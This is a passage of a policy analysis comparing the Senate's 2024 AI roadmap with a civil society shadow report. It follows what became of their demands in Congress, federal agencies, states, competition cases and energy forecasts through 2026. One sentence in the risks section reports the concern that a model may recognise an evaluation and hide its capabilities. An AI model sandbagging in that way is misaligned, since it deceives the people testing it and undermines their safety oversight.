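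Some of the money would go first to public bodies. The senators named CHIPS and Science Act accounts that belong mainly to the National Science Foundation, the Commerce Department and the Energy Department, whose national laboratories would get a share. As a reader of Mowshowitz's post explained, Congress had mostly paid for the act's chip subsidies directly but had only authorised the science spending, which still needed funding each year. Laboratories and universities also buy chips and cloud services, so some of the money could still reach the dominant suppliers. Spending records could show what share of each grant does, and a cost comparison could show whether publicly owned computers would do the same work for less.

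### Which risks count

The senators mentioned "potential doomsday scenarios" in their introduction. Experts at the forums had proposed regulating systems by technical measures, such as the amount of computation, or by how people use them. The senators preferred rules based on a system's capabilities. Under such a rule, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would face extra scrutiny even if its developer sold it as a writing assistant. Committees would work out when to require an evaluation before release and look for substitute measures for capabilities that tests could not yet measure directly.

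The senators discussed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system with abilities as broad as a person's, under national security. They noted that AGI has no agreed definition and asked committees to write a better one, estimate how likely AGI is and how great its risks would be, and base policy on the answers. In the same section, they raised the possibility of export controls on powerful AI systems and of classifying a system as secret if it would be too dangerous in an adversary's hands.

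The shadow report has no chapter on extreme risks. Its consumer chapter lists *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress*, by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others, in a table of evidence but doesn't discuss those risks. Shah told Hendrix that the debate had got stuck on existential threats and whether AI would "turn into the Terminator", while Congress could already hold hearings on procurement and oversight. The best argument for putting these issues first is that the groups could point to people AI had already harmed, whereas the senators were asking committees to estimate the chance of something nobody had yet defined.

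Whether a rule targets capabilities or uses affects which harms it covers. A rule based on capabilities would miss a tenant-screening program, which has hardly any dangerous capabilities but causes harm when a landlord relies on it. A rule based on uses could miss a powerful general model, because its developer need not declare a dangerous use. A Congress worried about both would need both kinds of rule, so the two documents' proposals compete for legislators' time more than they contradict each other. The roadmap's appendix includes a possible link between them. Several participants in the forum on long-term risk argued that work on existing harms would build the infrastructure to deal with later ones.

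People concerned with extreme risks disagreed about how well the roadmap addressed their concerns. Max Tegmark (2024), in *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, welcomed its recognition of the risks from AGI but called for regulation as soon as possible. Tegmark heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. The Center for AI Policy's *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) was harsher, saying the roadmap "has no destination". The center wanted a new government office to collect information about dangerous capabilities and prepare to intervene.

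Roll Call's *Senate AI ‘road map’ potentially a dangerous detour, critics say* (2024) reported that the senators had not mentioned extinction. They did not use that word, but they did use "doomsday", which is hard to read any other way. Mowshowitz found "existential" and "catastrophic" only once each, both in the appendix, but still counted the roadmap as a win because it included most of the important safety proposals under plainer names.

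Tegmark and the center were writing before the shadow report came out, but their complaint that the senators had done too little about extreme risks applies even more to the thirteen groups, who proposed nothing on the subject. The two camps were closer on method. Tegmark's objection to companies racing ahead without meaningful oversight fits well with the AI Now Institute's demand for proof of safety before release.

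Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, thought the senators had given these risks too much attention. Mittelsteadt liked their plans for training workers and measuring AI's economic effects, but objected to provisions aimed at "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". Those provisions included new export controls and a secrecy system modelled on the one for nuclear weapons.

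If the objection is that the risks lack empirical support, the testing that the senators proposed is a good way to answer it, and testers have more to find in today's much more capable models than they did in 2024. If a model helps to design a weapon in a test, that is strong evidence of danger, but a failure to help is weaker evidence of safety. As Mowshowitz pointed out, better instructions or a little further training may bring out an ability that the test missed, and a model may even recognise a test and hide what it can do.

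### What the groups got wrong about the roadmap

The groups wrote that the roadmap "pledges $32 billion of public money" while failing to commit to any regulatory guardrails. The senators only encouraged the executive branch and the Senate Appropriations Committee to work towards that level, without pledging any money. Hendrix made the same point to the authors when he said that much of the spending would need legislation.

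The second half of the claim is true only in the sense that the roadmap commits Congress to nothing. The senators wrote that the federal privacy law they supported should address data minimization, the main demand of the shadow report's privacy chapter. Access Now, which later signed the shadow report, commended this focus. The senators also asked committees to consider banning AI for social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour) and to review whether other uses should be banned or tightly limited. The groups could fairly have criticized the senators for not specifying how strict the data minimization rule should be. Instead they dismissed the roadmap's encouragement to regulate, even though they treated its encouragement to spend as a promise.

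"Put the Public in the Driver's Seat" could have made a better argument by comparing how specific the roadmap's proposals are. The roadmap sets a spending target of $32 billion a year, but its proposals on discrimination have no target, deadline or draft text. Nicole Gill of Accountable Tech, one of the thirteen groups behind the report, was more accurate when she said that the roadmap was "most concrete" on industry's priorities.

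The groups wrote that the environment was "entirely left out of the conversation", which is partly right. The senators did ask committees to address AI's rising energy demand and, where possible, reduce it. They also encouraged the government's energy statisticians to cover data centres in their regular voluntary surveys, which could produce some of the figures that the climate chapter calls on companies to publish. But the senators' stated reasons were to compete with China and keep energy costs down, and the roadmap's main text doesn't mention climate change, emissions or water.

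The groups also wrote that only "a handful" of their eleven subjects appeared in the roadmap. At least seven do, if only briefly: racial bias, accountability, labour, privacy, consumer protection, democracy and industrial policy. The roadmap does omit immigration, apart from a passage on visas for skilled workers. The groups accused the senators of ignoring the Department of Homeland Security's funding of police technology, but missed a passage that would have strengthened their case. It encourages legislation to expand the use of data analytics against illegal drugs by that department and other law enforcement agencies.

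Finally, "Put the Public in the Driver's Seat" offered industry's "universal praise" as proof that the process had produced an industry-friendly result. Industry praise was common but not universal. Roll Call reported a wide welcome from technology companies, and IBM's chief executive, who had attended the first forum, promised to help put the roadmap into practice. But the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz was disappointed by its treatment of open-source AI. Some praise also came from outside industry. Tegmark applauded the senators while asking for regulation, and Americans for Responsible Innovation (2024), an advocacy group, commended their leadership and called the roadmap an important step towards responsible AI.

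## How the report was received and what became of its demands

The shadow report drew far less comment than the roadmap, and most of it came from people who already agreed with the groups. The groups gave the report first to Axios, which ran a short item made up mostly of quotations. The item listed racial justice, labour and climate among the report's topics but left out competition and industrial policy, the two chapters most relevant to the Senate's spending plans.

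Other writers did not mention the report that week. Roll Call surveyed the roadmap's critics a day later and quoted Rashad Robinson of Color of Change, but left out the report his group had just helped write. *The Road to Regulating AI* (Frazier, 2024), a survey of reactions published on the legal site Lawfare four days after the release, also omitted it. Published criticism of the report itself is hard to find, and so are later citations in congressional hearings or bills.

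Sarah Myers West told Hendrix, in an interview published six days after the release, that none of the senators had replied either, and that she hadn't necessarily expected them to. No later reply has come to light. The groups had called it futile to engage with the roadmap, which left the senators little to respond to.

Some supporters' criticism of the senators was milder than the report's. Willmary Escoto, policy counsel at Access Now, called the roadmap "well-intentioned and seemingly a step forward" in the group's *U.S. lawmakers should govern AI to help people*, but thought it did nothing about the harms people already face.

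The most substantial response came from Public Knowledge, which campaigns for an open internet and had taken part in the forums. It called the roadmap an important step towards bipartisan agreement, but stood "fully behind" the criticism of how the senators had produced it. It also wanted a dedicated digital regulator to work alongside the antitrust and sector agencies, an idea none of the eleven chapters proposes. It saw NAIRR, the public computing programme for researchers, as a foundation for publicly accountable AI systems that could compete with private ones. Myers West was far more doubtful about such spending.

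Public Knowledge then added a twelfth issue, openness, which meant protecting open-source research and the fair use of copyrighted material. It argued that open research has supplied most of what outsiders know about AI's risks. Its support for fair use conflicts with the view of Nasser Eledroos of Color of Change, who told Hendrix that creators should have to opt in before companies train on their work. Fair use allows some copying without permission, so a strict opt-in rule would remove part of what Public Knowledge wanted to protect. The shadow report has no chapter on copyright, so its contributors did not have to choose between the two positions.

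The linguist Emily Bender, who had signed the report, judged the roadmap against it on a podcast with the sociologist Alex Hanna. In *Senate Dot Roadmap Dot Final Dot No Really Dot Docx*, Bender and Hanna (2024) noted that the senators had set out to hear from developers, deployers and users of AI, a list that leaves out the people AI is used on. They liked a few things, including money for AI testing at the government's standards institute. Hanna's best point was about the senators' reliance on existing discrimination law, which she said agencies were not enforcing against AI tools.

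### What Congress did

Schumer expected committees to produce bipartisan bills that the Senate could pass before the end of 2024, according to Frazier. Myers West thought Congress had already "run out the clock". The 118th Congress ended in January 2025 without passing laws on privacy, algorithmic discrimination or workplace surveillance.

She blamed the forums, but Rumman Chowdhury, who had briefed the working group, told Roll Call that the senators were unlikely to get specific legislation through anyway in an election year dominated by inflation. Both explanations could be true, because the forums took up the autumn of 2023, before the election year began. Roll Call also cited figures showing that 460 organisations lobbied the federal government on AI in 2023, up from 158 the year before.

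The demand for a privacy law came closest to being met. When the shadow report appeared, Congress was already considering the American Privacy Rights Act, a bipartisan draft built around data minimization. In June 2024 its sponsors removed the sections on civil rights and algorithms, civil rights groups turned against it, and a House committee cancelled its vote on the bill. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could have acted without Congress, and Frazier reported in May 2024 that observers expected its rule on commercial surveillance within weeks. The agency had not proposed a rule when the administration changed in January 2025.

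House Republicans proposed another federal privacy bill in 2026, which its backers promoted as an American alternative to Europe's rules, according to Roll Call's *Consent questions raised at data privacy bill hearing* (2026). Caitriona Fitzgerald of EPIC testified on 3 June, so at least one of the thirteen groups got the public hearing that the forums had not provided. Law360's *House Panel Spars Over Who Benefits From Draft Privacy Bill* reports that supporters called the draft a commonsense extension of nearly two dozen state laws, while opponents thought it weak and too favourable to companies. A weak federal law could leave people worse off than no federal law if it overrode stricter state laws.

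Later that month, key House members agreed on a narrower bill on children's online safety. Roll Call's *Bipartisan changes expected to kids’ internet safety bill* (2026) reports that the deal included provisions on privacy and data brokers, and changes meant to address Democrats' concerns about state laws. Even if the bill passed, it would fall well short of the general data minimization rule the groups had asked for.

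The Congress that received the shadow report had bills before it on discrimination and work, but neither of the two described here reached a floor vote. Senator Ed Markey's AI Civil Rights Act would have required independent testing for bias before and after companies deployed a system. The Stop Spying Bosses Act would have made employers disclose surveillance of their workers and limited what they could do with the data.

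The clearest new federal law was the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on 19 May 2025. It criminalizes publishing intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove an image after a valid request. The senators had called for legislation on such images in the roadmap. The groups had mentioned sexual deepfakes in their consumer chapter but had made no specific demand, and one signatory, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposed the act because it expected platforms to take down lawful posts as well.

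The annual spending laws that followed the roadmap provided nothing on the scale of the proposed $32 billion a year for civilian AI research. For 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting the National Science Foundation, one of the main agencies the senators had wanted to fund, by more than half, but Congress rejected most of the cut. NAIRR survived as a pilot. A bill to make it permanent passed committees in both chambers in 2024 but did not reach a floor vote. The administration later endorsed the programme in its AI plan.

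Congress therefore enacted little more of the senators' programme than of the groups'. The missing money also weakens one of the groups' main fears, that the roadmap would send large sums of public money to the technology giants. Those companies hardly needed it, since the International Energy Agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts the capital spending of five large technology companies at more than $400 billion in 2025. Even the full $32 billion would have been about 8% of that, which suggests that public spending alone could not have steered the industry as the groups hoped in their industrial policy chapter.

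### Federal enforcement and the states

The shadow report contrasts Congress's inaction with regulators' actions in a timeline. The timeline includes President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and the guidance for federal agencies that followed. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and his budget office replaced the guidance in April. The new guidance keeps some of the safeguards, since agencies must still test high-impact systems and assess their effects.

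Civil rights enforcement changed more. In April 2025 Trump signed an executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, directing agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. Workers can still sue employers under the Civil Rights Act, because an executive order can't repeal a statute. But rejected applicants rarely have the data they need to prove disparate impact, while federal investigators can demand it.

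This is a serious problem for the roadmap's approach, which relied on agencies to apply existing law. It is also a problem for the groups, because a new law enforced only by the same agencies would have been just as easy to neglect. A right for individuals to sue and a duty on companies to disclose how their systems perform would have protected such a law, but most of the report's chapters don't mention either.

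States had started to pass laws on these issues before the shadow report came out. Maryland's governor signed a privacy law on 9 May 2024 that limits companies to the personal data reasonably necessary for a product or service the customer requests, which is close to what the report's privacy chapter demands. Colorado's governor signed a law on algorithmic discrimination on 17 May, three days before the report's release. It required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination, and users to carry out impact assessments. Both laws show that legislators could turn such demands into statutes, but the report cannot have influenced either one.

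Illinois followed in August 2024 with a law barring employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, even an unintended one. But in 2025, Colorado's legislature postponed the effective date of its law, and in October of that year California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. The bill was among the closest equivalents to the labour chapter's demands.

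The industry's allies in Washington then tried to stop the states. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The bill would have preempted, or overridden, those laws while putting almost no federal rules in their place. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision. In December 2025 Trump signed an order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states' broadband funding. The order could discourage states from legislating, but only Congress or the courts can displace their laws.

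The Senate voted by a broad majority against banning state AI laws without setting federal rules to replace them. Some senators objected to the loss of state power or to the effect on particular laws, such as those protecting children and musicians, so the vote doesn't show that a majority supported the rules the groups wanted.

### Competition cases

The same timeline includes several inquiries into the market power of large AI firms, with mixed results. In January 2025 FTC staff reported on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and on Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the deals gave the cloud companies access to sensitive information and committed the AI developers to spending much of the investment on their partners' computing services. These findings support the groups' description of how money circulates in the industry, but the staff did not recommend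 unwinding the deals.

In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that it could not review Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as a merger, because Microsoft had influence over OpenAI but did not control it. In July, the group running its separate inquiry into cloud computing concluded that competition was not working well and recommended that the authority consider using its special powers over Amazon and Microsoft.

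The American case against Google's search monopoly went further. In September 2025 Judge Amit Mehta ordered Google to share some search data with rivals and barred exclusive distribution contracts, including those for its Gemini AI app. He refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser. The Justice Department had already dropped its request that Google give up its investments in AI companies. Existing competition law could therefore be applied to AI products, as the groups had argued, but the ruling came nowhere near the separation of cloud computing from AI that they wanted.

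The report's prediction about the partnerships looks too pessimistic so far. OpenAI and Anthropic still depend heavily on their big tech backers for money and data centres, but both remain separate companies and compete with those backers' models.

### What the groups did next

In her interview with Hendrix, Myers West called labour and community organising the front lines of AI policymaking, now that Congress had stalled. While the shadow report had mostly offered Congress a reading list, AI Now's June 2025 report, *Artificial Power*, developed this idea into a strategy for building political pressure. It urged campaigners to support worker organising and to show how the AI industry acts against ordinary people's interests.

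The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, favoured faster construction of data centres and fewer regulations. More than ninety organisations, including the AI Now Institute, responded with a joint statement, the People's AI Action Plan, which argued that technology and oil lobbyists should not write the rules for AI. Myers West said the White House plan was "written by and for tech billionaires" in a comment posted by the institute.

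The People's AI Action Plan was the closest thing to a sequel to the shadow report. More than twice as many organisations backed it, and it was far shorter, so it was better suited to showing how broad the opposition was than to specifying what a law should contain.

### The energy forecast

One claim in the shadow report's climate chapter can now be checked. The groups wrote that the IEA expected the energy use of "data centers that power AI" to double within two years and match Japan's consumption.

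The agency's actual forecast, reproduced in Open Legal Blog Archive's *The IEA Electricity 2024* (2024), was slightly different. The IEA estimated that data centres, AI and cryptocurrencies together used about 460 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2022, and expected them to use between 620 and 1,050 TWh in 2026, with a central estimate of just over 800. The forecast therefore covered four years, and consumption would double only towards the upper end of the range. The comparison with Japan, which uses roughly 1,000 TWh a year, also applies only to the upper end, which Data Center Dynamics' *Global data center electricity use to double by 2026* correctly called a worst-case scenario.

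Data centres' electricity use has grown more slowly than forecast. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts it at 485 TWh in 2025, up 17% from the year before. The older forecast also included cryptocurrency, which has to be subtracted before comparing the two. It accounted for about 110 TWh in 2022 and about 160 TWh in the central estimate for 2026.

| Data centres without cryptocurrency | TWh |
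|---|---|
| IEA estimate for 2022 | about 350 |
| Actual use in 2025 | 485 |
| 2026, if use grows by another 17% | about 570 |
| IEA's central forecast for 2026, made in 2024 | about 640 |
| Double the 2022 level | about 700 |

If the agency's two sets of figures are comparable, consumption will have risen by roughly 60% in four years. The rise would be under 40% over two years if counted from 2024, as the groups' wording implies.

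The groups were nearly right if their claim is read as covering only data centres focused on AI. The IEA reports that consumption by these centres rose by 50% in 2025 alone, and a second year of such growth would bring it to more than double its 2024 level. But they account for only part of the consumption of all data centres, so the comparison with Japan would be even further off.

The agency now expects the doubling later. Its report from earlier in 2026 projects that data centres will use 950 TWh in 2030, and its November projection is roughly 1,000 TWh, according to Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026). Demand would reach the level the groups expected for 2026 about four years late, partly because of shortages of chips, grid connections and power equipment.

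The groups had better evidence for their demand for disclosure. The IEA found that the energy needed for a given AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, while newer uses such as video generation and AI agents can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than simple text. Forecasting the net effect of these trends requires better data, and the agency called for more systematic disclosure by the industry. Data centre operators in Europe have had to report their energy use and emissions since 2024.

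The IEA expects data centre emissions to reach around 350 million tonnes in 2035, twice the present level but about 2% of the electricity sector's total. That increase is small relative to the chapter's claim that AI was worsening "the existential fight for our planet".

Congress took up the energy impacts of data centres through concern about household electricity bills. In July 2026 a House committee approved the Ratepayer Protection Act, which Davidson (2026), in *House committee approves data center energy bill*, calls Congress's first major bipartisan push on the issue. Electricity prices have an advantage over emissions as a political issue because voters in both parties pay them.

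### After the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January 2027. The newsletter Transformer judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely, but any bill will still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each house to override his veto. Bills that the outgoing Congress doesn't pass will expire, so the new majority would have to reintroduce them.

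Measures that both parties already support, such as those on children's privacy and the cost of powering data centres, probably have the best prospects. A ban on algorithms with a disparate impact would contradict the president's policy. The prospects for a general privacy law are somewhere in between, and the parties would have to agree on whether it overrides state laws.

Congress can hold hearings without the president's agreement. In 2024 Paromita Shah of Just Futures Law told Hendrix that she would ask why companies could black out their contracts with federal agencies as trade secrets if she sat on a Senate committee. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand those contracts and question the officials who signed them.
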